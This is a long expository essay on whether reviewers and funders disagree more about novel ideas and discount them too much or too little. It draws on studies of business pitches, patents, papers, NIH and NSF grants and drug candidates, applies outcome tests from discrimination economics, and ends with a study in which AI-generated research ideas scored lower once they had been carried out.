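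### Whether people disagree more about novel ideas

All these experiments used other people's judgement as the standard, which is least reliable where people disagree most. Johnson and Proudfoot investigated this disagreement in five studies, reported in *Greater variability in judgements of the value of novel ideas* (2024).

In the study of business pitches from *Shark Tank*, 1,927 people rated how novel the pitches were. A separate group of 1,000 then rated the value of the 250 most novel and the 250 least novel. Misirlisoy reports in *Why New Ideas Are Always Controversial* that value ratings were 7.28% more variable for the most novel pitches than for the least novel.

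Johnson and Proudfoot used 523 audience evaluations from the Sundance film festival between 2015 and 2022. Opinions varied more in adventurous categories, such as NEXT and Midnight, than in conventional ones, such as US Narrative. But the categories may differ in ways other than novelty, since some kinds of film always divide audiences.

In the most informative study, hospitality workers predicted how well 40 sandwiches would sell, and they disagreed more about the unusual ones. The researchers then asked some workers to imagine a restaurant that specialised in sandwiches no one had tried before. These workers disagreed more about the conventional sandwiches, probably because few people know how an ordinary sandwich would sell in a restaurant like that. The disagreement therefore seems to come from the lack of a shared point of comparison, not from the unusual sandwich itself.

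Johnson told Swift in an interview in *We already knew there's a bias against creativity* that the average effect across the studies was 0.63 standard deviations. An effect of that size means about three quarters of the novel ideas drew more varied opinions than the average conventional idea. The difference can be consistent but small, as the 7.28% figure shows.

### Why two field studies found no difference

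Boudreau and colleagues found no more disagreement over novel grant proposals than over familiar ones, and Teplitskiy and colleagues found the same for journal manuscripts. This may be because their evaluators were experts, who might share more points of comparison than the public does. But the Sundance audiences included critics and people from the film industry, according to the University of Utah, and the hospitality workers presumably knew something about selling food.

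Experts do not generally agree with one another more than other reviewers do, either. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The researchers expected reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject to agree more than general panel members, but these experts disagreed slightly more. The study did not measure novelty, so its data can't show whether novelty affects experts differently.

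Expertise may instead change how much people like novel ideas. *Linking the Divergent and Convergent Processes of Collaborative Creativity* reports an experiment on group creativity in which highly novel ideas were more likely than others to attract votes. But high-expertise groups voted for 31% of the highly novel ideas, compared with 38% for low-expertise groups. This difference in support does not explain why experts would agree about novel ideas.

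The studies also measured novelty differently. Johnson and Proudfoot's participants judged how unusual or unfamiliar a pitch seemed, while the two field studies used rare combinations of keywords or journals. *Does familiarity with an idea bias its evaluation?* treats novelty to the group and novelty to the individual as independent, since an idea can be new to an organisation but familiar to the manager whose team developed it. Johnson defines novelty as distance from a reference point, so maple syrup is newer to someone who knows only honey than to someone who has eaten artificial syrup. Reviewers may still have plenty to compare a proposal with when its pair of keywords is rare.

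If this were the whole explanation, evaluators should disagree more about work that is unfamiliar to them. Boudreau and colleagues could check this because they knew how far each proposal was from the evaluator's own research. Scores from distant evaluators varied no more than scores from close ones. However, all the evaluators were medical researchers at one university, so perhaps none was far enough from the subject for the difference to show.

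The most likely explanation is that the field studies could not have detected such a small difference. Boudreau and colleagues estimated that scores varied about 19% less for the most novel proposals than for the least novel, with a standard error of 16 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% less to 12% more, which includes a 7% increase.

Teplitskiy and colleagues measured disagreement coarsely, counting each recommendation as either positive (anything from acceptance to major revisions) or negative. With two or three reviewers, this measure can show only whether they were unanimous or split.

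Reviewers also disagree so much about manuscripts in general that a small increase in disagreement about novel ones would be hard to detect. *The present and future of peer review* cites a meta-analysis of 45 studies in which the average correlation between two reviewers of the same manuscript was 0.34. If the standard deviation of the noise in reviewers' ratings were 7% higher for novel work, the correlation would fall only to about 0.31. So the field studies are good evidence against a large increase in disagreement, but they do not contradict the increase that Johnson and Proudfoot found for business pitches.

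Teplitskiy and colleagues also argue against misjudgement on the grounds that the editors favoured novel papers. Editors are typically current or former researchers, so a cognitive bias against novelty should affect them as well as reviewers. The argument is strongest for finished work. Teplitskiy and colleagues accept that such biases may be stronger at earlier stages, when less is known, and most of the laboratory experiments used short descriptions that are more like proposals than papers.

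### Reading disagreement as risk

In Johnson and Proudfoot's last study, 401 investors decided whether to invest in a product after seeing a graph of how highly experts and colleagues valued it. The average rating was always the same, but some graphs showed more disagreement. Investors were 18% more likely to invest when the reviewers agreed, and they took disagreement as a sign of risk. The scientists in *Choose Your Moments*, by contrast, mildly preferred projects with varied scores.

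The investors' caution was partly reasonable, since disagreement is a sign of noise, but the noise justifies only a small discount. Suppose the noise in a single rating and the spread of true values both equal 1, so that the rating gets a weight of 0.5. If the noise is 7.28% larger, the weight falls to 0.46. An idea that someone rates three points above average then loses only about 0.1 points more than it would without the added noise. The extra loss is even smaller for an average of many ratings.

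Evaluators would misjudge a novel idea if they judged it by the amount of disagreement that is normal for conventional ones. Suppose 20% of ideas of both kinds succeed. Among conventional ideas, reviewers disagree about 20% of the future successes and 50% of the future failures, so disagreement lowers the chance of success from 20% to 9%. Among novel ideas, they disagree about 70% of both, so disagreement leaves the chance at 20%. An investor who had learned only from conventional ideas would still give a novel idea a 9% chance when reviewers disagreed about it.

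The investor study does not show that people make this mistake because, as Misirlisoy describes it, the researchers varied how much the reviewers agreed, not how novel the product was. Investors may have applied the same rule to every product or made some allowance for novelty.

Johnson calls mixed feedback "an ambiguous signal" and recommends asking evaluators what they are comparing the idea with. When he led a bomb-clearing unit in Afghanistan in 2010, he proposed that soldiers leave their armoured vehicles to look for buried explosives. Some colleagues thought this was brilliant, while others doubted he would survive two weeks. The sceptics were thinking of Iraq, where fighters often hid metal bombs above ground and soldiers could search for them with equipment from inside a vehicle. The new tactic worked much better in Afghanistan, so an average of the two opinions would have been a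 poor guide. But Johnson's advice also makes it easy to dismiss critics, because supporters can usually find some reason why a sceptic's experience does not apply.

*Disagreement Predicts Startup Success*, a study of 67 venture competitions, provides the strongest evidence that investors can be wrong to treat disagreement as a bad sign. The more the judges disagreed about a startup's quality, the more likely it was to succeed, especially if its proposition was unique. The data did not support the explanation that judges simply disagree more about risky ventures. The study's explanation is that an opportunity everyone recognises gives a founder no advantage over competitors, so the most valuable ideas are often ones that only some people believe in. That reasoning may not apply to research grants, because reviewers' doubts about a treatment do not make it more effective.

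## Do novel ideas do worse on average, or only vary more?

Base rates justify an average penalty only if novel ideas do worse on average, rather than just varying more. People who defend the penalty often say that most new ideas fail. This is probably true, but the usual figures provide little evidence about novelty.

### How often new products fail

One common figure is that companies need 3,000 raw ideas for each commercial success. It comes from Stevens and Burley's *3,000 Raw Ideas* (1997) and refers to substantially new industrial products. According to *Away With the Innovation Funnel Process* (2015), a Disruptor League blog post, Stevens and Burley drew on writing about projects and patents and on the experience of venture capitalists.

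Nobody tests most of the 3,000 ideas. Only 300 lead to even minimal action, such as a simple experiment, a patent filing or a discussion with managers. A summary from the University at Buffalo puts the odds of success at 1 in 300 for a submitted idea, 1 in 125 for a small project, 1 in 9 after detailed analysis, 1 in 4 in major development and about 60% at launch. The success rate is therefore 0.03% if all 3,000 ideas are counted, but about 60% if only those that reach launch are.

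Some of these figures are also partly guesses. *3,000 Raw Ideas = 1 Commercial Success*, one reader's collection of passages from the article, reports that people who managed inventions for a living estimated that 5% to 10% of patents had at least marginal commercial potential. Stevens and Burley multiplied 8% by 37.5 patents per 100 submitted inventions and got 3 useful inventions per 100, a figure based on what managers thought might sell rather than on actual sales.

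Empirical studies since 1977 have put the failure rate of new products at 40% or less, according to Castellion and Markham in *New Product Failure Rates*. They call the common claim that 80% or more fail a myth, and say it survives because of self-interest and people's readiness to accept what everyone else seems to believe. In *85 Percent of New Food Products Fail*, Aronoff uses a similarly high figure to promote a university course in product development, but allows that the true rate may be closer to 40%. That rate matches Stevens and Burley's 60% chance of success at launch.

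None of these figures compares novel ideas with familiar ones. If 80% of novel products fail and 80% of familiar ones do too, the failure rate gives no reason to prefer either. Failure rates also leave out how much the successes are worth.

### Patents

Fleming (2001), in *Recombinant uncertainty in technological search*, treated patented inventions as combinations of components and asked whether inventors did worse with unfamiliar components and combinations. As Ke and colleagues explain, he identified the components by each patent's technology subclasses and measured an invention's usefulness by how often later patents cited it. His statistical method can estimate the average and the spread separately. Unfamiliar components and combinations led to inventions that were less useful on average but varied more in usefulness.

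This is the clearest support for the view that novel ideas are worth less, but a later study of one field found almost the opposite. *Technology familiarity, recombinant novelty, and breakthrough invention* (Arts and Veugelers, 2015) examined 26 years of US biotechnology patents and found that inventions combining familiar components for the first time were more useful on average, more likely to be breakthroughs and less likely to fail.

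The two results may differ because biotechnology is unusual, or because new combinations and unfamiliar components have different effects. An inventor who combines two well-understood techniques only has to work out how they interact, while one who uses an unfamiliar component also has to learn how that component behaves.

If the second explanation is right, the case for the penalty in the medical-school experiment is weaker. The new keyword pairs that Boudreau and colleagues counted are mostly new combinations of established concepts, which is closer to what Arts and Veugelers studied. Their biotechnology patents are also closer to medical research than patents in general are, although a granted patent is much further along than a six-page proposal.

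New combinations may not be the best sign of a new idea. *The double-edged sword of recombination*, a study of nanotechnology patents, counted a patent as novel if its text started a new topic. These patents tended to come from searching within a narrow area rather than from combining distant ones. Economic value depended on both novelty and broad combination.

### Papers and delayed recognition

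For scientific papers, the main evidence comes from Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against novelty in science*. They scored each paper's novelty by looking for pairs of journals in its references that no earlier paper had cited together, giving more weight to pairs from distant areas. Their sample was 1,056,936 articles published in 2001, according to their VoxEU column. Only 11% contained a new pair, and more than half of those contained just one. They called a paper highly novel if its score was in the top 1% of its field.

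They then counted citations over 14 years and adjusted for field, the number of authors and references, and whether the authors came from different countries. Highly novel papers had a 15% wider spread of citations than papers with no new pair, and 40% higher odds of being among the 1% most cited papers in their field. Among papers with the same number of citations, highly novel ones also had 26% higher odds of being cited by another top paper.

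These results show that novel papers vary more, but not whether they do better or worse on average. A modest shortfall among ordinary novel papers could cancel out the extra successes. With 40% higher odds, about 14 in 1,000 highly novel papers reach the top 1%, instead of 10. Suppose a top paper gets 500 citations and every other familiar paper gets 20. Familiar papers then average 24.8 citations. Novel papers would match that average if those outside the top 1% got about 18 citations each, and fall below it if they got fewer.

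The results also depend on how long citations are counted. When Wang and colleagues counted them for less than three years, highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited. From the fourth year they were more likely to be, and their advantage kept growing. Moderately novel papers, which had new pairs but scored below the top 1% of their field, were at a disadvantage over periods shorter than five years and had a clear advantage only after at least nine.

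An evaluator who relies on recent experience could therefore learn the wrong base rate. A panel member who looks up similar projects from the last three years would see few major successes among the novel ones and might mark down the next novel project, reasoning soundly from misleading data. Delay is not universal, however, since the journal study by Teplitskiy and colleagues found some evidence of the opposite pattern.

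Citations measure how other scientists receive a paper, which is not quite the same as its worth. Wang and colleagues found that highly novel papers were more likely to be among the most cited only when they counted citations from other fields. The novel papers also appeared in journals with an Impact Factor (the average number of recent citations per article) 18% lower than that of comparable papers. If scientists are prejudiced against novel work in their own field, they will cite it less and keep it out of prominent journals. This bias would then lower the same citation counts that researchers use to test for it. Citations can also overstate a paper's worth, since a paper that joins two fields has more potential readers and may be cited more without being better.

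### Novel grants

In *The effect of novelty on the future impact of scientific grants*, Zhuang and Acuna (2019) measured the novelty of funded projects instead of papers. They analysed about 170,000 grants that the NSF and the NIH awarded between 2008 and 2016, along with 920,000 resulting publications. They trained a computer model on the topics in grant summaries from the previous two years, then used it to score each new grant by how unusual its mix of topics was, from 0 for the least novel to 1 for the most novel.

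Papers from the most novel 10% of grants were more likely to be among the 10% most cited in their field and year. These grants also produced about as many papers as the rest. In a separate analysis, grants with a novelty score of 1 had more expected citations per paper than grants with a score of 0, by about 47 at NSF and 17 at NIH. Zhuang and Acuna describe this as roughly a doubling across the two agencies.

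The doubling is between the two extremes of the scale, so the difference between two typical grants would be much smaller. The researchers adjusted for journal prestige but not for field, and some fields have far more citations than others. The NIH estimate also lost statistical significance in two of five checks with different settings. The comparison of the most cited papers within each field is more convincing because citation differences between fields don't affect it.

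A larger problem is that every project had already won a grant. Suppose the true values of proposals are normally distributed, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 for familiar proposals, and a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 for novel ones. A panel that correctly funds everything above 6 would fund about 16% of each kind. The funded familiar proposals would average 6.5 and the funded novel ones 7.1. Someone who saw only the funded projects would think novel ideas were better, although the novel proposals averaged one point lower before selection.

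In this example the panel used the same bar for both kinds of proposal, so the wider spread alone reversed the order. A higher bar for novel proposals would increase their apparent advantage. Zhuang and Acuna reply that reviewers often disagree and may predict impact poorly, in which case the funded projects would more closely resemble the whole pool. They acknowledge that the evidence on reviewers' predictions is mixed and hope to also study unfunded proposals.

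The same problem affects papers and patents, since both have already passed some form of review. Selection can hide a lower average for novel work, but it can't easily explain a lower average that remains among the work that passed. This makes Fleming's result more persuasive and the other studies' favourable results less so.

### New drugs

Drug development provides better evidence because researchers can observe many of the failures. Companies usually patent a molecule before they test it seriously, so even an abandoned drug leaves a record. *Missing Novelty in Drug Development* (Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou, 2021) used these records to compare novel drug candidates with derivative ones.

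They measured novelty by chemical structure. The similarity of two molecules is the number of chemical features they share, divided by the total number of distinct features in the two. If two molecules have 50 distinct features between them and share 41, their similarity is 0.82. A drug counted as novel if it was unlike every earlier candidate that had reached human trials. Mevacor, the first approved statin (a cholesterol-lowering drug), had a similarity of 0.25 to its closest predecessor. Zocor, which US regulators approved four years later, had a similarity of 0.82 to Mevacor.

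Krieger and colleagues followed 19,127 drug candidates and compared those that the same company began developing for the same disease at about the same time. A candidate one standard deviation more novel was 4.4 percentage points less likely to win approval. Since 18% of all candidates won approval, this is a relative reduction of about 24%. Novel drugs fail more often, but most failures have nothing to do with novelty, because about four in five candidates fail anyway.

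Some of the extra failures may also occur because companies give up more readily on novel drugs, since a drug can fail either when regulators reject it or when the company stops work on it. Krieger and colleagues found no significant difference in approval between novel and other candidates that had reached the third and last phase of trials.

They estimated average value from the change in a company's share price when it received a patent on a drug. The patent comes early, so the price change should reflect investors' view of the chance of failure. Patents on candidates one standard deviation more novel were worth about 10% more. By this measure, novel drugs had a lower chance of success but a higher average value.

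The estimate depends on investors judging novel drugs correctly, and it covers only 701 candidates from 231 listed companies. It also conflicts with a simpler calculation. Krieger and colleagues estimate that novel drugs are worth about 20% more once approved. If they are also 24% less likely to be approved, their average value should be 0.76 × 1.2 = 0.91 times that of less novel drugs, or 9% lower. The two estimates may differ because they come from different samples, or because failed drugs still have some value, which this calculation ignores.

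### What failures are worth

In *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment*, Frankel, Krieger and colleagues (2025) measured what later projects gained from earlier ones, including failures. They began with 17,630 drug candidates that had not yet reached human trials. Of these, 7,938 entered trials and 1,379 won approval.

Again, novel drugs failed more often. An increase of one standard deviation in novelty lowered the chance of passing from the first phase of trials to the second by about 3%, from the second to the third by 14%, and from the third to the market by 9%, or by about 24% overall. (The difference in the last step conflicts with the earlier finding of no significant gap after the third phase.) But the novel drugs that were approved earned over 25% more a year. Multiplying 0.76 by 1.25 gives 0.95, so the two effects seem nearly to cancel out. When the researchers estimated this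 directly, counting failed drugs as earning nothing, they also found that novel drugs that entered trials earned about as much on average as the others.

They then added the revenue of successors, meaning later drugs with a similar structure. Proellex, a treatment for uterine fibroids (growths in the womb), never reached the market because of safety concerns. It had five successors, including the emergency contraceptive Ella, which is now on the World Health Organization's list of essential medicines. A one-standard-deviation increase in novelty raised successors' revenue by about $2.2 million a year, or 32% of the average. Across all drugs, the successors of unapproved candidates earned over $16 billion a year, compared with about $10 billion for successors of approved ones.

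Frankel and colleagues somewhat favour novel drugs by crediting each successor to its earliest similar predecessor, so a derivative drug often loses the credit to the drug it copied. The results were similar when they divided the credit among all similar predecessors. But a successor might have appeared even without the earlier drug, and revenue measures neither profit nor the benefit to patients.

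This evidence suggests that an evaluator who treats a failed novel project as worthless will undervalue it. But about half of the successors' revenue went to rival companies, so a company has less reason than a public funder to count successors' revenue as part of the project's value.

### Worse ideas or weaker screening

Novel drugs succeed less often in trials, but they may not be worse ideas. Frankel and colleagues propose that companies know more about derivative drugs and can discard bad ones before trials. Suppose there are 100 derivative and 100 novel molecules, and 20 of each would work. If existing research lets companies drop 40 of the 80 bad derivative molecules but none of the bad novel ones, then 20 of the remaining 60 derivative molecules succeed in trials (33%), compared with 20 of the 100 novel ones (20%).

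Both success rates are correct, but they apply at different stages. An evaluator deciding which drugs to take into trials should use the lower rate for novel ones, while an evaluator judging the original ideas, before any screening, should expect novel ideas to succeed as often as others. A research proposal may be closer to an unscreened idea, so applying failure rates from later stages to it could produce an unwarranted discount.

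Consistent with this explanation, derivative drugs were more likely than novel ones to progress through trials even when Frankel and colleagues excluded those that followed an approved predecessor. Companies therefore seem to learn from failures as well as successes, rather than only copying drugs that succeeded.

Frankel and colleagues assume rather than show that novel and derivative molecules start out equally good. They accept that nobody can test this directly, since many early ideas leave no record. Novel molecules may instead include a larger share of both likely failures and potential blockbusters from the start. Companies took candidates into trials about 15% less often for each standard deviation increase in novelty. If they chose only the most promising novel candidates, the revenue from those drugs overstates the value of novel candidates in general.

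### Where the evidence supports a lower average

| Ideas compared | Average result for novel ideas | Spread and chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Patents with unfamiliar components and combinations (Fleming) | Fewer citations | Wider spread |
| Biotechnology patents with new combinations of familiar components (Arts and Veugelers) | More useful | More breakthroughs and fewer failures |
| Papers from 2001 (Wang and colleagues) | Unclear | Wider spread and more top papers, but only after several years |
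| Papers from NSF and NIH grants (Zhuang and Acuna) | More citations | More highly cited papers |
| Drug candidates (Krieger and colleagues; Frankel and colleagues) | Similar revenue, or higher patent value | Fewer approvals, but more revenue from approved drugs |

Only the patent evidence directly supports the claim that novel ideas do worse on average, and that result may depend more on unfamiliar components than on new combinations. For papers, the evidence supports the claim that novel work varies more in its outcomes. For drugs, it supports a lower chance of success for novel candidates, but there is little sign that their average value is lower among those that companies chose to test.

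The drug results suggest that the correct penalty depends on what a funder asks its reviewers to estimate. Reviewers estimating the probability that a project will work should usually rate a novel drug lower. Those estimating its expected value may have no reason to do so, and might even rate it higher if they count what later projects could learn from it. The medical-school evaluators rated only impact, so a high failure rate justifies their low scores less than it would if they had been asked about feasibility.

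None of these studies followed rejected proposals, so they can't show how good novel proposals are before a panel chooses among them. The base rate needed to justify the medical-school penalty is therefore unknown. Novel proposals at that stage could be much worse than the drugs and papers that survive, but an evaluator who assumes a difference as large as 2.67 points on a ten-point scale goes well beyond the outcome data.

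## How to tell an excessive discount from a correct one

Nobody has a reliable base rate for novel proposals, so a low score alone can't show whether an evaluator discounted too much. Economists who study discrimination face the same problem. When employers offer less to workers from one group, they may dislike the group, hold a correct belief about its average performance, or hold a wrong one. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) argue in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* that researchers have neglected wrong beliefs. Of the 105 papers they reviewed that tested for discrimination, published in ten economics journals from 1990 to 2018, fewer than 7% tested whether beliefs were accurate.

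The comparison applies to inference but not to morality, because nobody owes an idea equal treatment. Judging a person by a group average, by contrast, can be unfair even if the average is right.

### One pattern of decisions, three explanations

By the shrinkage formula, an evaluator's best estimate of an idea is m + w(x − m), where m is the average for its kind, x is her reading and w is the weight on that reading. If she accepts ideas whose best estimate reaches a bar u, she needs a reading of at least

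x = m + (u − m)/w.

Suppose familiar ideas average 5, w is 0.5 and the bar is 6. A familiar idea then needs a reading of 7. Now suppose the evaluator demands a reading of 8 from novel ideas, with the same w. Any of these could be the reason:

- Novel ideas average 4, and she knows it. With a bar of 6, the required reading is 4 + 2/0.5 = 8.
- Novel ideas average 5, but she believes they average 4. The calculation is the same.
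- Novel ideas average 5, and she knows it, but she sets a bar of 6.5 for them. The required reading is 5 + 1.5/0.5 = 8.

She accepts and rejects the same ideas in each case. If novel ideas average 4, the discount is correct. If they average 5, she rejects novel ideas worth between 6 and 6.5 while accepting familiar ideas of equal worth. That is a bias, unless she sets a higher bar for them on purpose and the funder's goal justifies it.

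Faulty reasoning can lead an evaluator to misjudge a group's average. Bohren and colleagues describe a theory in which people exaggerate whatever distinguishes a group. For example, old people make up a larger share of the population in Florida than in the rest of the United States, so someone may wrongly conclude that most Floridians are old. Similarly, an evaluator who knows that novel drugs fail somewhat more often might believe that nearly all novel projects fail.

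Wrong averages can also come from missing information. An employer may know how two groups compare in the whole population but not know that only the best members of one group apply. A reviewer could similarly underrate novel work if researchers submit only unusually strong novel ideas and she doesn't know it. Her error would still be a bias, even if her reasoning were faultless.

Bohren and colleagues showed in an experiment how easily researchers could mistake a false belief about a group's average for dislike of the group. Some participants acted as workers and answered a set of questions. Others acted as employers, who saw profiles of 20 workers and stated the highest wage they would pay each one. The profiles gave details such as nationality, gender, age and favourite films, but not how well the worker had answered.

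Employers offered Americans lower wages than Indians, although the Americans had answered at least as many questions correctly on average. When asked, employers predicted that Americans would do much worse, and this mistake explained most of the wage gap. A researcher who assumed that employers knew the true averages would have concluded instead that they disliked Americans. Once the researchers told employers the true averages, the employers corrected their offers to ten further workers. A funder could try the same with reviewers of novel ideas, but it would first need to know how well novel ideas do on average.

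### The outcome test and its flaw

In 1957, the economist Gary Becker proposed looking at how accepted cases turn out. If a bank lends to Black applicants only when they are exceptionally creditworthy, its Black borrowers should repay more often than its white borrowers. Researchers have since applied this "outcome test" to hiring, policing and publication. If accepted novel ideas do better than accepted familiar ones, the test implies that evaluators held the novel ones to a higher standard.

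The outcome test can give the wrong answer even with perfect data. Suppose every project, familiar or novel, must be worth at least 6 to be accepted. The accepted familiar projects are worth 6, 6.5 and 7, which average 6.5. The accepted novel projects are worth 6, 8 and 10, which average 8. The test would suggest a bias against novelty, although both groups faced the same threshold. The novel projects have a higher average because some of them are far above the threshold. Only projects at the threshold show where it is, and those are worth 6 in both groups. Economists call this problem infra-marginality.

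The outcome test can also err in the opposite direction. Suppose evaluators require novel projects to reach 7 and familiar ones only 6. If the accepted novel projects are worth 7, 7.2 and 7.4, and the familiar ones 6, 7.5 and 9, the familiar projects have the higher average, 7.5 against 7.2. Someone using the test would then wrongly conclude that evaluators favoured novelty, when they had set a higher bar for it.

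*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) analysed 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that infra-marginality could make the outcome test's results misleading in practice.

Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, propose a partial remedy, which is to look at acceptance rates as well. If evaluators accept a smaller share of one group, and those they accept do better, this suggests that they held that group to a higher bar. Gaebler and Goel prove that this conclusion is correct under a condition that holds roughly when evaluators' estimates vary about as much in both groups. They found that the condition held approximately in data on lending, law school admissions, bail and police searches.

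The condition is likely to fail for novel ideas if their values vary more than those of familiar ideas and evaluators can detect some of that variation. Suppose evaluators' estimates average 5 for familiar ideas, with a standard deviation of 1, and 3.5 for novel ideas, with a standard deviation of 2. If the bar is 6 for both, evaluators accept about 16% of familiar ideas and 11% of novel ones. The accepted familiar ideas are worth 6.5 on average and the accepted novel ones 7.0. Both parts of the combined test therefore wrongly indicate a higher bar for novel ideas.

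A better approach is to estimate the value of proposals that only just clear the bar. Researchers in other fields have done this by comparing strict and lenient decision makers who receive similar cases more or less at random. Suppose two panels each review 100 novel proposals. The strict panel accepts 20, worth 8 on average, and the lenient one accepts 25, worth 7.6 on average. The totals are 160 and 190, so the five extra proposals are worth 6 each on average. If the same calculation for familiar proposals gives 5, the panels are holding novel proposals to a higher bar.

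This calculation assumes that the lenient panel would accept everything the strict one would, and more. That is doubtful in grant review, where reviewers often disagree about which proposals are best. Even a sound estimate would show only the size of the error, not its cause. In the earlier example, a novel idea at the bar is worth 6.5 whether the evaluator has the wrong average or deliberately sets a higher bar.

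### Risky grants at the NIH

Azoulay and Greenblatt's study of NIH renewals is a good test case because it uses both renewal rates and outcomes. It covers 37,222 investigators and 103,164 funding cycles between 1980 and 2015, 45.2% of which the NIH renewed. Azoulay and Greenblatt measured risk in four ways, using the papers each grant had produced by the renewal decision. The table compares the riskiest tenth with the safest tenth.

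| Measure of risk | What it measures | Shortfall in renewal rate (percentage points) | Shortfall after adjusting for publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | Gap in citation rank between the grant's most and least cited papers | 9.5 | 4.3 |
| Disruption | How often later work cites the grant's most disruptive paper without citing its sources | 11.1 | 4.6 |
| Pivoting | Share of keyword pairs that the investigator had not used in the previous five years | 6.9 | 9.2 |
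| Standing out | Share of keyword pairs absent from other funded proposals in the same review group | 4.0 | 3.0 |

(For disruption, the tenths are relative to all biomedical papers of the same year, not to other grants.)

All these figures adjust for the investigator's age, degree, gender, citations and earlier funding, as well as the institution and the review group. The last column also adjusts for how many papers the investigator published and in which journals. It is unclear which column is better. Without the adjustment for publications, differences in investigators' ability could be mistaken for effects of risk. But a risky project may lose its renewal because it produced fewer papers, and then adjusting for publications hides part of the penalty.

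Azoulay and Greenblatt measured novelty by the share of keyword pairs that had first appeared in the biomedical literature within the previous three years. More novel grants had an advantage in renewal about as large as the disadvantage of riskier ones, and taking novelty into account barely changed the penalty on risk.

The measures of risk also have weaknesses. They are based on work already done, so they are useful only if the renewal proposal is about as risky. Two of them rely partly on citations that came after the panel's decision. A single poor paper can make a grant look risky on the measure of extreme outcomes, and a panel may be right to count that paper against the investigator. Some investigators never applied for renewal, though the 2015 application success rate suggests that most did.

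### Whether the penalty on risk is excessive

One reason Azoulay and Greenblatt give for thinking the penalty is too large is that it is steeper where evaluators know least, in novel areas and among novice investigators. They argue that exploration is most valuable when nobody knows how much a line of research is worth, so a sensible funder would tolerate more risk in those cases.

The evidence for this pattern is mixed. The penalty on pivoting was about 58% steeper among grants of above-average novelty than among the rest, but the penalty on disruption showed no clear difference. The penalty on extreme outcomes was slightly steeper in the more novel half of grants, but not in the most novel quarter or tenth. The results were more consistent for investigators on their first grant, whose penalty was about 80% steeper for standing out and about a third steeper for extreme outcomes, with smaller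 and less certain differences for pivoting and disruption. In a revised abstract, Azoulay and Greenblatt write that the penalty is sharper for new investigators but only "tends to be sharper" for more novel research.

This argument doesn't use outcomes, so the flaw in the outcome test doesn't affect it directly. But renewal rates have a similar problem, because they depend on how many grants are close to the bar for renewal. Suppose the bar is 6 and risk lowers a grant's estimated worth by half a point. If estimates for established investigators average 6 before that reduction, with a standard deviation of 2, their renewal rate falls from 50% to 40%. If estimates for novices have the same average but a standard deviation of 1, their rate falls from 50% to 31%. The penalty looks almost twice as steep for novices, although the panel marked both groups down by the same amount.

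The panel's estimates for novices may well be closer together, because it should keep its estimate near the average when it knows little about an investigator. It also has good reason to rely more on the results of a novice's first grant, because it has little other evidence. A steeper penalty could therefore arise even if the panel judged everyone correctly. The value of exploration is a stronger argument for making a first award than for renewing it, since the first award has already provided some of the information.

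The other argument is an outcome test. Among renewed grants, those in the riskiest tenth had 46% more patent citations to their papers than grants in the middle 80% when ranked by extreme outcomes, more than twice as many when ranked by disruption, and 36% more when ranked by pivoting. The difference was smaller when grants were ranked by standing out, and could be due to chance. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite Becker and conclude that the NIH holds risky proposals to a higher bar.

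The flaw in the outcome test applies here. The results of risky research vary widely, so the risky grants that clear a given bar should do better on average even if the bar is the same for all. Patent citations make this worse because a few grants receive most of them. The average renewed grant had about 11 patent citations and the median grant had one, while the most cited had 2,887. We can therefore learn very little from the average about grants that only just won renewal.

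The combined test doesn't solve the problem. Risky grants were renewed less often and had more patent citations, a pattern Gaebler and Goel take as evidence of a higher bar. But their guarantee may not hold when one group's prospects vary more than the other's, and these grants are risky because their outcomes vary more.

A further difficulty is that the patents cite papers from the cycle the panel had just reviewed, not work that the renewal paid for. Another is that the result for extreme outcomes reverses after adjustment for publications, with the safest tenth receiving 64% more patent citations than the middle group.

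Azoulay and Greenblatt also looked at the cycle after renewal. Papers from grants that had ranked higher on extreme outcomes, disruption or pivoting received more citations, though investigators who had pivoted published fewer papers. They consider this evidence less convincing because it uses publications and citations from one cycle to predict the same measures in the next. It also covers only renewed grants, so it has the same flaw. The study is good evidence that the NIH penalizes risk, but not that the penalty is too large.

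### When the discount is too small

Evaluators can also discount novelty too little, as they probably do with some surprising findings. Suppose scientists test 1,000 surprising claims, of which 10% are true, and 1,000 unsurprising ones, of which half are true. Their experiments confirm 80% of true claims and, by mistake, 5% of false ones. They will then report 125 surprising findings, of which 80 are true, and 425 unsurprising ones, of which 400 are true. If other scientists repeat the experiments, about 53% of the surprising findings and 76% of the unsurprising ones will hold up. A journal that trusts both kinds equally because the evidence looks equally strong discounts the surprising ones too little. This argument applies only to novel work whose conclusions are also improbable.

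Overoptimism among scientists and inventors could have a similar effect. Azoulay and Greenblatt suggest that some researchers propose risky projects because they overestimate the chance of success or the value of the result, and that this might justify some restraint by funders. They cite research on the benefits that investigators expected from new treatments in late-stage cancer trials.

Optimism makes the discount on novelty too small only if people exaggerate more about novel ideas, or if evaluators correct less for exaggeration about them. Suppose applicants claim a 50% chance of success for every project, when the true chance is 40% for familiar projects and 10% for novel ones. A reviewer who halves every claim to 25% will underrate the familiar projects and overrate the novel ones.

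Research ideas generated by AI provide a more direct test. In an earlier study, expert reviewers rated ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from human researchers, and expected them to work better. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then randomly assigned each of 43 researchers one of these ideas to carry out, 24 from the model and 19 from humans. The researchers spent about 100 hours on average running the experiments and writing a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas had come from.

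| Score (1 to 10) | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure used in both reviews. After the projects were completed, the human ideas scored slightly higher, but with so few projects this difference could be due to chance.

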